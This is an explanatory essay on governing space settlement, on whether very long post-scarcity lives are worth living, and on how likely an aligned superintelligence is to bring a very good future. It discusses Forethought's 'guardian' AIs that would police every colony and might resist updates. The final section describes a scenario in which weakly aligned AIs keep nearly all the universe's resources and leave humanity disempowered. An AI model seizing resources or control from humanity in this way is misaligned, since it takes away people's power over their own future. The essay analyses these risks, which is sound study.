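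Distance makes it harder for honest traders to tell when they are being cheated. Forethought imagines that Earl on Earth promises to run "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible, and Andy in Andromeda promises to run copies of Earl in return. From space, computers running hedonium look much the same as computers running copies of Earl. If Andy cheats, Earl will keep his side of the bargain for two million years before he finds out, and other traders may need even longer to learn that Andy can't be trusted.

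A free-for-all could also waste the resources that everyone is competing for. If whoever reaches a galaxy first owns it, each claimant has a reason to use more energy than the others to get there sooner. Travelling to Andromeda at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light instead of 99 per cent takes about three and a half times as much energy and shortens the 2.5-million-year trip by about 23,000 years. Forethought doesn't know how much of a star's energy such a race could consume. In the worst case, those who cared only about acquiring more would win.

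The most extreme danger is that one reckless civilisation could destroy everyone else. Some physicists think empty space may not be in its most stable state. If so, some event might create a bubble of more stable space that grew at the speed of light and destroyed every particle it met. Nobody knows whether this could happen or whether any machine could cause it. Cosmic rays collide at far higher energies than particle accelerators on Earth can reach and have not created such a bubble, but an advanced civilisation might try things that never happen in nature.

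If such a catastrophe is possible, even tiny risks add up. Suppose people settled a million star systems in each of 20 billion galaxies, and each system had a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of ever causing one. The expected number of catastrophes would be 20. Forethought calls such a catastrophe a statistical inevitability, which is true only if physics allows it and the systems can go wrong independently.

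### A guardian on every probe

Nobody can punish such acts afterwards, so someone has to prevent them on the spot. The Space Governance Supplement suggests in passing that every probe could carry a "nightwatchman ASI", an artificial superintelligence that would stop the new colony from seizing space that belonged to others. The name comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that only protects people's rights.

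Forethought develops this remark into a plan in which every probe leaving the solar system would have to carry a guardian. On arrival, the guardian would keep enough power to defeat anyone in the colony, monitor the growth of industry and prevent any new superintelligence from interfering with it. It would inspect how people used their computers, prevent forbidden acts and require any further probe to carry a copy of itself. It could also enforce contracts for anyone who wanted this, so Earl could rely on the guardian in Andromeda to check on Andy. The colony would otherwise govern itself. The guardians might also collect taxes for shared purposes such as defence against aliens, though Forethought says this part is uncertain.

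The forbidden acts would have to include destroying the universe and causing astronomical suffering, as well as taking other people's property. Forethought wants enforcement to be perfectly reliable, and hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make this possible. To keep the overall risk of catastrophe at 1 per cent with the same number of colonies, the chance of failure would have to stay below about one in two quintillion per colony, assuming that any guardian's failure would lead to a catastrophe.

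A mistake in the design would also spread to every settled world. Using several designs makes it less likely that every guardian is faulty, but more likely that some are. If each design has a 1 per cent chance of a fatal flaw, using a single design means a 1 per cent chance that every guardian is faulty. With ten independent designs, that is almost impossible, but the chance that at least one design is faulty rises to nearly 10 per cent. Several designs are therefore better if a failure would harm only one region, but worse if a single failure could destroy everything. Putting three different designs on every probe and requiring two to agree might help with both problems, as long as a faulty guardian could not overpower the other two.

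Changing the rules later would also be difficult. Forethought suggests that if everyone voted for a new prohibition, all the guardians could adopt it. But people in about nine tenths of the reachable galaxies could never send a vote to Earth. A warning about a newly discovered way to destroy the universe would travel no faster than the destruction itself, and colonists elsewhere might make the same discovery before it arrived. The guardians would need the judgement to recognise such dangers for themselves, but the more judgement they have, the more they resemble the all-deciding AI ruler that Forethought wants to avoid. Forethought also considers postponing settlement until people have discovered nearly all possible technology, which would leave fewer surprises.

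Rules that were too broad and too hard to change could end moral progress, and a guardian that refused every update would preserve its makers' errors. But a dishonest group could rewrite the rules if they were too easy to change. Whoever controlled the updates would command unbeatable machines on every settled world, which would realize Deudney's fear of a single ruling power on a much larger scale.

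Privacy would suffer even if nothing went wrong. The guardian might have to monitor every large industrial site in a star system, and it would have to inspect any computer powerful enough to hold suffering minds. Forethought would not trust any present government with such powers, since a system that finds terrorists can also find dissidents. It says it would probably oppose its own plan without strong guarantees that the guardians could enforce only a narrow code. No one can give such a guarantee for any powerful AI today. Aviel Parrack long opposed this kind of governance because it might lead to tyranny, but he has become more sympathetic. He now thinks preventing catastrophe matters more than he had realised, and that people might set definitions of catastrophe and tyranny that are loose enough to amend later.

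The guardians could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has carried groups of galaxies too far apart to affect one another. Neighbouring groups are a few million light years apart, and that distance doubles every 12 billion years, so this would take roughly 150 billion years. Forethought thinks most lives might come after that. Disasters could no longer spread between groups, but the guardians would no longer protect victims of cruelty within them.

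### Dividing space later

MacAskill would put off these decisions to keep options open, but in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* he gives a reason to act early on the solar system. Its resources could provide about a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A country or company that seized them first could outgrow all its rivals, turn a brief technical lead into permanent dominance, and then decide how to divide everything else. Countries that wanted to leave the galaxies for later would therefore have to agree quite soon that nobody may take the solar system.

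Ord's figures imply that waiting to settle space would cause negligible physical loss, but the delay would be harder to maintain politically. Plan A sets a deadline on its agreement between America and China because treaties break down and hidden laboratories improve, and a ban on launching probes would face the same pressures for much longer. One illegal launch would not forfeit the whole universe, because a guardian travelling at 99.9 per cent of the speed of light would overtake a rogue probe at 99 per cent within about 1,100 years, even if the rogue had a ten-year start. The guardian could then reach distant galaxies first, but the rogue probe's owners would already hold the nearer stars.

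In *How to make the future better (other than by reducing extinction risk)*, MacAskill also proposes that major new institutions should end unless their members renew them. One of his models for governing superintelligence is Intelsat, the American-led international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founding agreements of 1964 were provisional, and the members replaced them in 1973. An expiry date would be a useful safeguard for a body that allocates asteroids, but it would be dangerous for the guardians, since a colony could wait for their authority to run out.

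People could also launch the probes before deciding who owns the destinations. A radio message travels slightly faster than a probe at 99 per cent of the speed of light, so instructions sent up to 25,000 years after the launch would still reach Andromeda first. The probes could hold the galaxy in trust until the message arrived. The margin is only ten years for a star 1,000 light years away, and practically zero inside the solar system, which has the resources that could make one country dominant.

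## Would a long life without need be worth living?

The owner of a galaxy as far away as Andromeda would wait about five million years for the first news from it, but in 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams argued that even a few centuries of life could be too long. Hopeful AI scenarios strengthen his worry because machines also take over most of the work that fills people's time today.

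### The woman who was 42 for three centuries

Williams named his essay "The Makropulos Case" after a play by Karel Čapek. Its heroine, Elina Makropulos, owes her long life to an elixir, and in Williams's telling she has been 42 years old for three hundred years. By then she is bored and indifferent to everything, and she chooses to die rather than take the elixir again.

Williams distinguished two kinds of desire. Some, such as the wish to avoid toothache, matter only to people who expect to be alive anyway. Others, which he called categorical desires, give a person a reason to stay alive, such as the wish to finish a book or see a child grow up. He thought an endless life would eventually use up a person's categorical desires, and that everything that could happen to a woman of Elina's character and still matter to her had already happened.

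Elina Makropulos might have escaped boredom by becoming a woman with different interests, but Williams thought this would create another problem. Someone who hopes to live for ever wants to be the one who survives, and wants that future life to have some connection with what they care about now. Suppose a doctor promises a composer that she will be happy in 900 years, but will care nothing for music and will have forgotten everyone she loves. She might accept that the happy person will be her and still find little to look forward to. For Williams, an endless life either becomes tedious or changes the person so much that it is no longer a life they had reason to want.

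### Pleasures that come back and people who change

John Martin Fischer, an American philosopher, replied in "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad" (1994). He argued that some pleasures do run out, since a man who climbs a mountain to prove that he can doesn't need to prove it again, but that people enjoy good food, music and sex again after a suitable interval. The blog Against Professional Philosophy (2020) summarises Fischer as saying that such pleasures could return endlessly if people spaced them well. This answers the charge that every pleasure must run out, but it doesn't quite meet Williams's demand for a categorical desire, since a person can enjoy dinner every evening without thinking it a reason to go on living.

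Other critics look for categorical desires that have no end. 1000-Word Philosophy's *Is Immortality Desirable?* (2020) gives the example of a scientist who wants to know how the universe works, and also mentions love, friendship and self-improvement. Williams had already considered scholars, and doubted that research could hold anyone's interest for ever unless it absorbed them so completely that little of their own character remained.

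Williams's argument also seems weaker for people whose main interests lie outside themselves. In *Immortality and Boredom*, Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014) distinguish wanting to eat a warm biscuit from wanting one's child to enjoy one. A person may run out of new things that can happen to someone of their character, but they can still take an interest in the lives of new children, friends and strangers.

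A more artificial remedy is to forget. Someone who lost all memory of a favourite novel could read it every century as if for the first time. But someone who forgot enough to make all of life fresh again would also lose most of their connection to their past, which is the problem Williams saw in a change of character.

The most persuasive reply is that people change a great deal in an ordinary lifetime and rarely regret it. A seven-year-old who wants to drive trains would see little appeal in the life of a contented fifty-year-old tax lawyer, but nobody concludes that the child has no reason to grow up. The change happens gradually, mostly through experiences and choices that make sense to the person at the time. Critics therefore say Williams holds an endless life to a standard that nobody applies to a normal one.

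The philosopher A. G. Gorman reads Williams in a way that avoids this objection, but finds that even the best version of his argument supports a weaker conclusion, that some people with an unusual psychology might enjoy living for ever, though nobody has good reason to bet on being one of them. *Immortality and Meaning* (2009) concludes that neither side has firm grounds for its claims. That seems fair, since Elina Makropulos is fictional and no real person is known to have lived past 122.

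### A thousand years or for ever

Bostrom estimates that stopping ageing would give people about 1,400 more years on average, and the replies to Williams are much stronger for a life of that length than for an endless one. A person who read one book a week for a thousand years would finish about 52,000. Google counted roughly 130 million books in 2010, so this reader would have read 0.04 per cent of them. Someone who spent twenty years on each career could have fifty in the same time. Williams could answer that the reader might tire of books long before running out of them. But that is a guess about psychology, and people's tastes probably differ.

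A mind with a fixed amount of memory can be in only a finite number of states, so if it lived forever it would eventually have to repeat itself exactly. But even a 1,000-bit memory has about 10³⁰¹ possible states, far more than the number of moments in any life that known physics allows. A real person would therefore never be forced to repeat a state exactly, but could run out of interesting ones.

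Even gradual change could replace almost all of a person's aims over a long enough life. Suppose someone kept 90 per cent of their aims from each century to the next. After a thousand years they would still have about a third of their original aims, which may be more than many people keep from childhood to old age. After ten thousand years they would have almost none. The person at the beginning would then have little stake in the life of the person at the end, even though each century led naturally to the next.

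Whether people can end a long life matters at least as much. New Statesman's *Is the quest for immortality worse than death?* (2019) describes an elixir that can't be reversed, taken by people who can't kill themselves. Taking it would be a terrible gamble. Elina's elixir was much safer because it wore off, and a treatment for ageing would presumably be similar, since a person could stop taking it. Gorman's warning would then be much weaker, because someone who turned out to have the wrong psychology would lose only the tedious years before they gave up. But deciding to die may be very hard, even for someone who is thoroughly bored. Backups would make it harder still, because a person who had left copies with a company or government couldn't be sure that their death was final.

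### Yudkowsky's rules for a world worth living in

Boredom was also a common argument against extending life. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered it in Fun Theory, a series of posts from 2008 and 2009. The LessWrong wiki entry *Fun theory* describes the aim as keeping curiosity and the love of learning alive in people whose needs are easily met and whose minds have outgrown all their old challenges. Yudkowsky's *31 Laws of Fun* (2009) turns the series into advice for imagining a good future. He tells readers to picture an ordinary day after people have got used to living there, because never having to work again sounds wonderful to an exhausted peasant but may not be much fun two months later.

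One of his rules, "High Challenge", is to replace drudgery with better challenges rather than remove all effort, since making a video game easier doesn't always improve it. Another, "Continuous Improvement", is that each person's life should keep getting better, which is very demanding over a long life. A life that improved by 1 per cent a year would be about 21,000 times as good after a thousand years, and it is hard to see what that would mean for anyone with a human brain. Either the improvements would have to become tiny, or people would have to grow into beings who could appreciate them.

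Yudkowsky prefers growth, at a careful pace. Smarter people get bored faster, but they can also take on challenges they could not have understood before. He thinks people should become smarter quickly enough to make sense of their old experiences, but not so quickly that they become disoriented. He accepts the change of character that worried Williams, but wants it to be gradual enough to be welcome.

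Yudkowsky's rule "Amputation of Destiny" directly concerns superintelligence. Most people dislike being overshadowed, and a story loses its hero once a god can solve every problem in it. His example is the Culture, the civilisation in Iain Banks's novels, where vastly superior machines run everything that matters. He suggests either changing people so that they don't mind being unnecessary or keeping the powerful minds out of people's activities. The world could run on stable rules, the same for everyone, with no machine arranging individual lives. Plan A comes fairly close to this by giving AIs the power to stop coups and nuclear wars but leaving everyday policy to people.

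### When no effort is needed

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) assumes that people have built superintelligence safely and used it well, then asks what anyone would do all day. The book takes the form of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom and distinguishes two conditions that are easy to confuse.

In a world that has merely overcome scarcity, people don't need jobs, but they still have to exercise to get fit and study to learn a language. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy". He argues that societies should respond by developing a culture of leisure, with an education that prepares people for hobbies, art, friendship, nature and sport. Hammerton (2024), in a review also titled *Deep Utopia*, finds this answer persuasive.

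"Deep redundancy" begins when machines make this effort pointless too. Tiny robots could condition a person's muscles overnight, and an AI could edit a new language into the brain. Bostrom calls such a world "post-instrumental", because nobody needs human effort as a means to anything. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), he compares practical needs to an insect's outer skeleton, which holds the soft parts in shape. Some wants would remain, since two billionaires can't both own the world's longest yacht, but neither could get a longer one by working harder.

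No whole society has tried living without useful work, so history offers little guidance even about the shallow version. In 1930 the economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that people would work 15 hours a week within a century, but Bostrom estimates that they work perhaps a quarter less than they did in 1930. They have spent most of the extra wealth on consumption, partly to keep up with their neighbours.

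Bostrom thinks five sources of value would survive deep redundancy:

- Pleasure, which he thinks people dismiss too easily because they picture drug addicts.
- The content of experience, such as taking delight in beauty or understanding a deep truth.
- Activities that people value for their own sake.
- Artificial purpose, which comes from a goal that people set themselves together with limits on how they may reach it. A golfer has to use a club and may not carry the ball to the hole.
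- Ties to other people and to tradition, which make it matter who does something. A machine can make a better scarf, but it can't make the one that a grandmother knitted.

Like Fischer, he expects some pleasures to return indefinitely. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, he suggests that a person's 162,330th cup of tea, on their 200th birthday, may be as good as one they drank a century earlier.

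Yudkowsky's rules cast doubt on artificial purpose. He argues that having an easy way round a challenge makes it feel less real, even to people who refuse the easy way. If so, climbing Everest would mean less once anyone could ask a machine to put them on the summit. The evidence so far mostly favours Bostrom. A pilot landed a helicopter on Everest in 2005, and people still climb it on foot. Computers have beaten the best chess players for decades, yet millions of people still play. But these climbers and players know their skill is rare among people, and they return to lives in which other things depend on them, so their example doesn't show whether games alone would be enough.

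Alexander doubts that sport would survive complete knowledge. If a computer could predict from a weightlifter's genes and training exactly how much they would lift next year, the contest would be decided by who followed the programme most faithfully. And if people can redesign their bodies, it is hard to say what counts as an unfair advantage. He likes Bostrom's brief suggestion of zones where the machines don't help and a climber who falls really dies, though somebody would have to decide in advance whether to rescue a climber who fell into a crevasse and changed their mind.

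Some people want their lives to make a difference, and games don't provide that. Bostrom suggests, among other things, that a friend could give them a purpose by asking for something only they could do. Alexander finds some versions gimmicky, such as a person promising to be miserable unless their friend climbs Everest, though he points out that most people today don't change the world either. But a nurse who could easily be replaced still knows that somebody has to do her job, which wouldn't be true in Bostrom's world.

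At a deeper level, Bostrom answers that a life might have meaning without producing anything of value. The philosopher Thaddeus Metz holds that a meaningful life must aim at the good and actually bring some of it about. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good that already exists, which people in his utopia could do better than anyone can now. Hammerton replies that Bostrom shows only that one plausible theory of meaning allows such a life to be meaningful, and doesn't defend that theory against the others. Bostrom also doesn't explain how to weigh a loss of meaning against a gain in pleasure, which we would need to know to judge whether the exchange was worthwhile.

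Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* objects that Bostrom keeps humans too much at the centre, since people who lived to see such a world would not keep their present bodies and desires. Bostrom does consider a "plastic" world, in which people can reshape their own minds as easily as their surroundings, and so could switch off boredom. This would remove the tedium that Williams feared, but it would make his other worry more serious. If a machine installs a person's contentment, that contentment is no longer evidence that their life suits them.

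### Raising a child when a machine could do it better

Parenthood is a hard test for these ideas because the child also has an interest in the result. In *AI and the meaning of life*, Cuthbertson quotes a passage from the book in which Bostrom imagines a superintelligence that could build a perfect substitute parent. People who insisted on looking after their own children would then be harming them slightly.

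People already disagree about a milder version of this question. On the 80,000 Hours podcast, Rodriguez and Wiblin discuss a "supernanny" whose company a child finds even more enriching and enjoyable than the parent's. Wiblin asked people whether using one would be good parenting, and about half said it would be good and half bad. He asked informally, so the exact split means little, but the answers suggest that many people want something from a parent besides the best available care.

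They may, for example, want a particular relationship. Parents treasure a child's drawing because their child made it, and a child may value a bedtime story more because her father is reading it. A machine could read better, but it could not be her father. If it had no feelings, it could not love her either, however well it behaved. People today don't think that parents must hand their children over to whichever adults would raise them best. Being brought up by people who love you seems worth a slight loss in the quality of care, though none of this would justify serious neglect.

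Parents and machines could also share the work. A machine might detect an illness or prevent a fatal accident while the parents did the rest, including some things they did badly. This would fit Yudkowsky's rule against reducing people's need for one another. Parents would still have something real to do, but they would know that the machine could take over at any moment. That would probably spoil the experience for some of them.

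Twenty years of raising children would take up only about 1.4 per cent of a 1,400-year life. People could have more children later, but if every couple had two each century and nobody died, the population would double every hundred years and be about 16,000 times as large after 1,400 years.

### Why described utopias put readers off

Medieval peasants dreamed of the Land of Cockaigne, where cheese fell from the sky and nobody had to work. Many people now have plenty of food and free weekends, but don't think they live in paradise. Bostrom says most people can name several dystopias but hardly any utopias, and wouldn't want to live in the utopias writers have described. A world like this one but without childhood leukaemia would obviously be better. As such improvements add up, however, the world starts to seem unnatural, like a face after too much plastic surgery.

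Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, says in *Visualizing Utopia* that descriptions of utopia sound dull because they lack conflict, homogeneous because everyone lives in much the same way, and alien because they differ so much from the present. A writer can avoid sameness by stressing that everyone is free to choose, but then readers have nothing to picture. The LessWrong user icely writes in *icely's shortform* that Karnofsky's solution is to imagine a range of futures, starting with today's world plus a few specific changes and moving step by step towards more radical ones.

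Two of Karnofsky's reasons are about how a utopia is described more than what it would be like to live in. A story needs conflict to keep readers interested, but few people want more conflict in their own lives. A writer can follow only a handful of characters, while a real utopia would have billions of people living in different ways. The strangeness of a utopia is harder to dismiss, because readers may be right to reject a world that has no place for what they love. Alexander treats the difficulty as a test of *Deep Utopia*. After finishing the book, he isn't sure he could write a story set in Bostrom's world whose characters lead lives that outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful.

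Yudkowsky thinks a better future should shock us at first. If someone brought Benjamin Franklin into the present, some of what he saw would horrify him, and Yudkowsky thinks this would be because the world has improved. A commenter on the post asks how Yudkowsky knows that Franklin would be wrong. The question is fair, because people whose values had become worse would also say that their horrified ancestors were wrong.

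The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who blogs at Hands and Cities, thinks people underestimate how good the future could be, especially when they imagine today's most obvious problems solved and stop there. In his view, moving from a repaired version of the present to the best possible future would be more like waking up than like leaving a mediocre job for a beach holiday. He takes the word "Utopia" from Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia" (2008). Writing as a possible future self of the reader, Bostrom asks readers to remember the best moment of their lives, consider how quickly it faded, and imagine what it would be like if such moments were only the beginning.

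If Carlsmith is right, a reader's distaste or enthusiasm for a described utopia is poor evidence about the real thing, because the description leaves out most of what would make it good. John Stuart Mill suggested comparing two kinds of life by asking someone who has tried both, but nobody has tried Carlsmith's. Even if people who had changed enough to enjoy it reported that it was wonderful, someone reading their report today would face the same doubt as Williams's critics do about whether the change was worth making. The step-by-step approach helps because people could judge each change while they still remembered life before it. It would take much longer than remaking the world at once, but people who did not age would have the time. A separate worry is that they might settle for something far short of the best.

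### How long people say they want to live

Most Americans did not want even a modest version of this future when the Pew Research Center asked them in 2013. Pew asked roughly 2,000 adults whether they themselves would want medical treatments that slowed ageing and let the average person live to at least 120. While 56 per cent said no and 38 per cent said yes, 68 per cent thought that most other people would want the treatments. The median ideal lifespan was 90 years. Respondents thought such long lives would be bad for society, by 51 to 41 per cent, and about two thirds expected that only the rich would get the treatments.

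People's answers depend on what they imagine a longer life would be like. Pew asked about treatments that would slow ageing but did not promise good health, and some people probably pictured decades in a nursing home. In a survey of 1,000 Americans that Yaniv Donner and colleagues published in 2016, a clear majority wanted to live to 120 or longer if they were guaranteed good physical and mental health. Fewer did without that guarantee.

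But health does not remove all the reluctance. In a 2021 paper, the psychologists Michael Barnett and Jessica Helphrey asked 911 young and older adults whether they would use a hypothetical treatment that let them live for ever at an age of their choice. More people refused than accepted in every age group, including the oldest, and men were more willing than women. The difference between this result and Donner's fits the distinction between a very long life and an endless one, though the two surveys asked different people and worded their questions differently.

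Respondents to all three surveys faced an imaginary choice they may never have thought about. A 40-year-old who says 90 years would be enough may feel differently at 89 if still healthy. None of the surveys included a question about living in a world where machines do everything, which could make a longer life more attractive or much less so.

The split in opinion nevertheless matters for calculations that count extra years as a benefit to everyone. Bostrom, for instance, reaches a break-even risk of 97 per cent for launching superintelligence by assuming that everyone would value all 1,400 years. Suppose only the 38 per cent of Americans who said yes to Pew did, while everyone else valued only another 80, twice what they could expect without superintelligence. The average would be about 580 years, and the break-even risk would still be 93 per cent. But for each person in the larger group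 it would be 50 per cent. A gamble can therefore be worthwhile on average even though most people would refuse it, because a minority wants so much more time.

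## How likely is an aligned superintelligence to bring a very good future?

Bostrom calculates his break-even figures by assuming that superintelligence either kills everyone or gives people long and good lives. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a similar view among people who expect superintelligence, that the future will be either terrible or wonderful depending only on alignment. Forethought rejects this view because an intelligence explosion would bring many problems besides alignment. People could survive, keep control of AI and enjoy their lives, yet still lose most of the good the future could have contained.

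### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) uses two numbers to describe humanity's prospects. "Surviving" is the chance that humanity gets through this century without extinction, permanent disempowerment or anything else that would destroy nearly all the value of the future. "Flourishing" is how good the future would be on average if humanity did survive in this sense, as a percentage of the best future it could realistically reach. He estimates Surviving at close to 80 per cent or more and Flourishing at 10 per cent or less.

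If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is exactly 80 per cent and Flourishing is exactly 10 per cent, the expected value of the future is 8 per cent of the best. Removing every risk of catastrophe would add 2 points, raising it to 10 per cent. Making every surviving society as good as possible would add 72 points, 36 times as much, raising it to 80 per cent. Even raising Flourishing from 10 to 12.5 per cent would add as much value as removing all risk of catastrophe.

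The comparison leaves out how hard each goal is. People know some ways to make a pandemic or a nuclear war less likely, but hardly anyone knows how to make a future civilisation ten times better. MacAskill considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that the two goals have roughly equal priority.

MacAskill and his co-author Fin Moorhouse measure the 10 per cent on a scale where extinction is worth 0 and the "best feasible future" is worth 100 per cent. Only one possible future in 10,000 is better than the best feasible one. They place every other future on the scale by comparing it with a gamble between these two outcomes. A future is worth 10 per cent if it is as good as a 10 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They call a future "mostly great" if it is worth at least 50 per cent, and a "eutopia" if it is worth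 at least 90 per cent.

A low score therefore doesn't mean that anyone's life is bad. A future could be a thousand times better than the present and still score 1 per cent, if the best future were a hundred times better again. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that the scale has uncomfortable implications. On that scale, people should hope for a 60 per cent chance of eutopia and a 40 per cent chance of extinction rather than the certainty of many futures that seem wonderful. They add that hoping for this gamble is different from choosing it, since it may be very wrong to take large risks with other people's lives. A reader who finds even the hope absurd has a reason to think that those futures deserve a higher score.

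### A wonderful world with one mistake

To show how a good future could fall short, MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a "common-sense utopia". A hundred billion people live on Earth or in space, all extremely happy and free to do almost anything that doesn't harm others. Bargaining has replaced war, nature has recovered, and animals hardly suffer. Most people would probably think this was about as good as a society could get.

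But the society might contain far more digital minds than people. Suppose that 99 minds in every 100 were digital, and that their owners could do whatever they liked with them, as with any other software. This could be a disaster even if the digital minds weren't suffering. If they had feelings and their lives were much poorer than they could have been, the society would have wasted most of its potential, while its human citizens saw nothing wrong.

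Giving digital minds full rights could also be a mistake. They could copy themselves much faster than people have children, so they would soon have most of the votes and control most of society. On a view that gives special importance to human values, this too might lose almost everything worthwhile. MacAskill and Moorhouse say there is often no safe option that every reasonable moral view would accept.

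People could also be wrong about what makes a life go well. Some philosophers think only pleasant experience counts, while others include knowledge, friendship and beauty. Today both groups recommend much the same things, such as money, education and health. An advanced civilisation might have to choose between creating minds that feel constant bliss but know nobody and learn nothing, and creating minds that lead rich lives with less pleasure. Each group would see the other's choice as a terrible waste.

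The number and length of lives raise similar problems. If adding happy lives makes the world better, a hundred billion people would be a tiny population for the reachable universe. But on some views a life adds value only if its total happiness passes a threshold. By that standard, a universe filled with happy digital minds that each ran for only an hour could be worse than an empty one.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think history shows how easily people live with grave moral errors. Since the invention of farming, most people have lived in societies that had slavery, denied women their rights or punished criminals with great cruelty, and often even the victims didn't see that this was wrong. Tens of billions of farm animals now live in misery each year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Other people would name different disasters. An opponent of abortion would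 point to more than 70 million abortions a year, and a communist to capitalism.

This history is good evidence that moral errors are common and hard to notice, but weaker evidence that they last, because people eventually abolished slavery in nearly every country. A future civilisation would have much longer to correct its mistakes, unless it had made them permanent.

### Multiplying the factors

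MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the value of a future may work like a product of several factors, so a low score on any one makes the total low. For example, five factors might each be scored between 0 and 1: how society treats digital minds, what it thinks wellbeing is, how many people there are, how much suffering it allows and how it uses space.

| Society | Scores | Average score | Product |
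|---|---|---|---|
| Good at everything | 0.9 on all five | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| One serious mistake | 0.9 on four, 0.1 on one | 0.74 | 0.07 |
| Middling at everything | 0.5 on all five | 0.50 | 0.03 |

The society with one serious mistake has an average almost as high as the first society's, but its product is only about a ninth as high.

In MacAskill and Moorhouse's version, each of the five scores is drawn independently and is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The expected product is about 0.03. Three quarters of futures score below about 0.034, and only one in a thousand reaches 0.48. By their definition, the best feasible future in this model would score about 0.64, and only about six futures in a thousand would be worth at least half as much.

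These results depend heavily on the assumption that the five scores are independent. If a society that did well on one score tended to do well on the others, very good futures would be much more common. In the extreme case where all five scores are always equal, the expected product rises from 0.03 to 0.17. The even spread between 0 and 1 is also arbitrary. If the scores were independent but spread evenly between 0.5 and 1, the expected product would be 0.24.

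Multiplication doesn't suit every factor. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare a future with one flaw to the life of a person who has everything except good health, and say that severe depression or chronic pain may remove much of what makes that life better than an ordinary one. But it is hard to believe that a future of happy and free people would be nearly worthless just because it lacked diversity. The argument about digital minds is stronger because it doesn't need multiplication. If digital minds made up 99 per cent of all minds, ruining their lives could lose up to 99 per cent of the value even if one simply added up how well each life went.

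MacAskill and Moorhouse also find it surprisingly hard to construct a moral view on which the common-sense utopia would be close to the best possible future. If value grows in proportion to resources, a society has to use nearly all the matter it can reach, and use it in exactly the right way. If value has an upper limit, a society could reach that limit without using everything. But if the limit applies to the whole universe, including any civilisations elsewhere, humanity's contribution may be too small to come near it, and using more resources would still be better.

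MacAskill and Moorhouse mainly consider views that rank whole futures from an impartial standpoint. Someone who thinks that people who are never born miss nothing, and who cares mostly about the living and their descendants, would find the common-sense utopia much easier to accept. They might answer that such a person would soon want more, since people often think one change would make their lives almost perfect, then get it and find other things to want. That explains why a utopia stops seeming like one to the people who live in it, but it doesn't prove that their new wishes matter as much as the old ones.

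### Agreement and trade

MacAskill and Moorhouse think future people are unlikely to reach a near-best future, though aiming for it would help. They compare such a future to a small island, which a ship can still reach if the crew navigates well. Society might get there if nearly everyone came to hold the correct moral view and acted on it. Alternatively, a minority might hold that view and get most of what it wanted by trading with everyone else.

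People might come to agree on moral questions partly because superintelligent advisers could settle the facts behind their disputes, such as which machines have feelings. Campaigns against slavery also show that arguments can change what almost everyone believes. But owners who profit from digital minds would have a strong reason to believe that their property feels nothing, and might train their AI advisers to agree. Some people would refuse to reconsider their views. Others might accept every fact and still disagree, as someone who values only pleasure could disagree with someone who also values knowledge. If no moral truth exists apart from what people care about, there is little reason to expect people who start with different values to end up agreeing. If there is such a truth, following it may mean doing things that few people want to do.

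Trade requires much less agreement. Suppose half of humanity wants a beautiful Earth and comfortable homes near the Sun, while the other half wants to fill distant galaxies with happy minds. If each side starts with half of everything, they can swap, and both get nearly all of what they want. The nanotechnology researcher Eric Drexler calls this kind of prospect "Paretopia", a term Forethought mentions. He argues that AI could make everyone so much richer that, for most people, securing that abundance matters far more than getting a larger share of it.

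Trade works less well between people who want the same galaxies for different purposes. If ten groups each own a tenth of the universe and each wants to use all of it in its own way, swapping galaxies gains them nothing, and each group gets 10 per cent of what it wants. They can do better only by finding a use that several of them value. If every group considered one such use 60 per cent as good as its own ideal, adopting it everywhere would make them all six times better off. Nobody knows whether such compromises exist between, say, a hedonist and a religious conservative.

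Threats could undo the gains from even successful trade. A group might threaten to create suffering minds unless others gave it more galaxies, and it might sometimes carry out the threat to show that it was serious. In draft work, MacAskill tentatively gives suffering four to ten times as much weight as happiness. If a tenth of all resources went into creating suffering and the rest into happiness, the future would be worth half as much as the best possible one at the lower weight, and slightly less than nothing at the higher. A ban on such threats would therefore do more good than many trades, but somebody would have to enforce it across the galaxies.

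Trade also requires that several people have something to offer. If one person or government owned everything, those who held the correct moral view would have nothing to bargain with. MacAskill and Moorhouse see no reason to expect such people to be better than others at winning a war.

### Comfort with almost none of the universe

Humanity might also live well under AIs that keep nearly everything for themselves. The LessWrong essay that estimates the resulting loss at 4 billion galaxies treats this outcome as likely if AI development continues on its present course. The AIs would need to be only weakly aligned. Having learned from human writing, they might care about humanity roughly as much as people would care about a civilisation of intelligent octopuses. Few people would want the octopuses to die out if keeping them alive took almost no resources.

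A superintelligence could keep people alive using very little of its resources. A millionth of the Sun's output, divided equally, would give everyone alive today about 47 gigawatts, the output of several dozen large power stations. The superintelligence would also have little reason to mistreat people. Farm animals suffer because people want cheap meat, and conquerors exploited defeated people for their labour, but a technologically mature superintelligence would need nothing that people could provide. If it decided to keep them at all, it could easily run their small territory well.

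But an AI that cares only a little about people would have no reason to give them more than a small share of resources. People could then never equal the strongest minds, because that would take far more matter and energy than the AIs had set aside for them. After the stars had burned out, a small reserve would also support fewer people or run out sooner. In a reply to readers, the essay's author guesses that humanity has about a 2 per cent chance of getting a significant part of the reachable universe, a 20 per cent chance of extinction and a 1 per cent chance of a future distorted against people's wishes. That leaves about 77 per cent for comfortable disempowerment.

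Some readers doubt that a superintelligence would spare people just because doing so would take few of its resources. One repeats Yudkowsky's comparison, in which an AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to give up less than half a billionth of the sunlight to leave the Earth its share. That is like asking someone with $10 billion for about $4.50, and billionaires don't usually give $4.50 to a stranger who asks. The author answers that billionaires would have to refuse most requests because they get so many, while there is only one humanity. The same reader also points to humanity's poor record with indigenous peoples, and to species that died out because people didn't care enough about them. The author replies that people do spend something on endangered species, and that the same fraction of a superintelligence's resources would be plenty.

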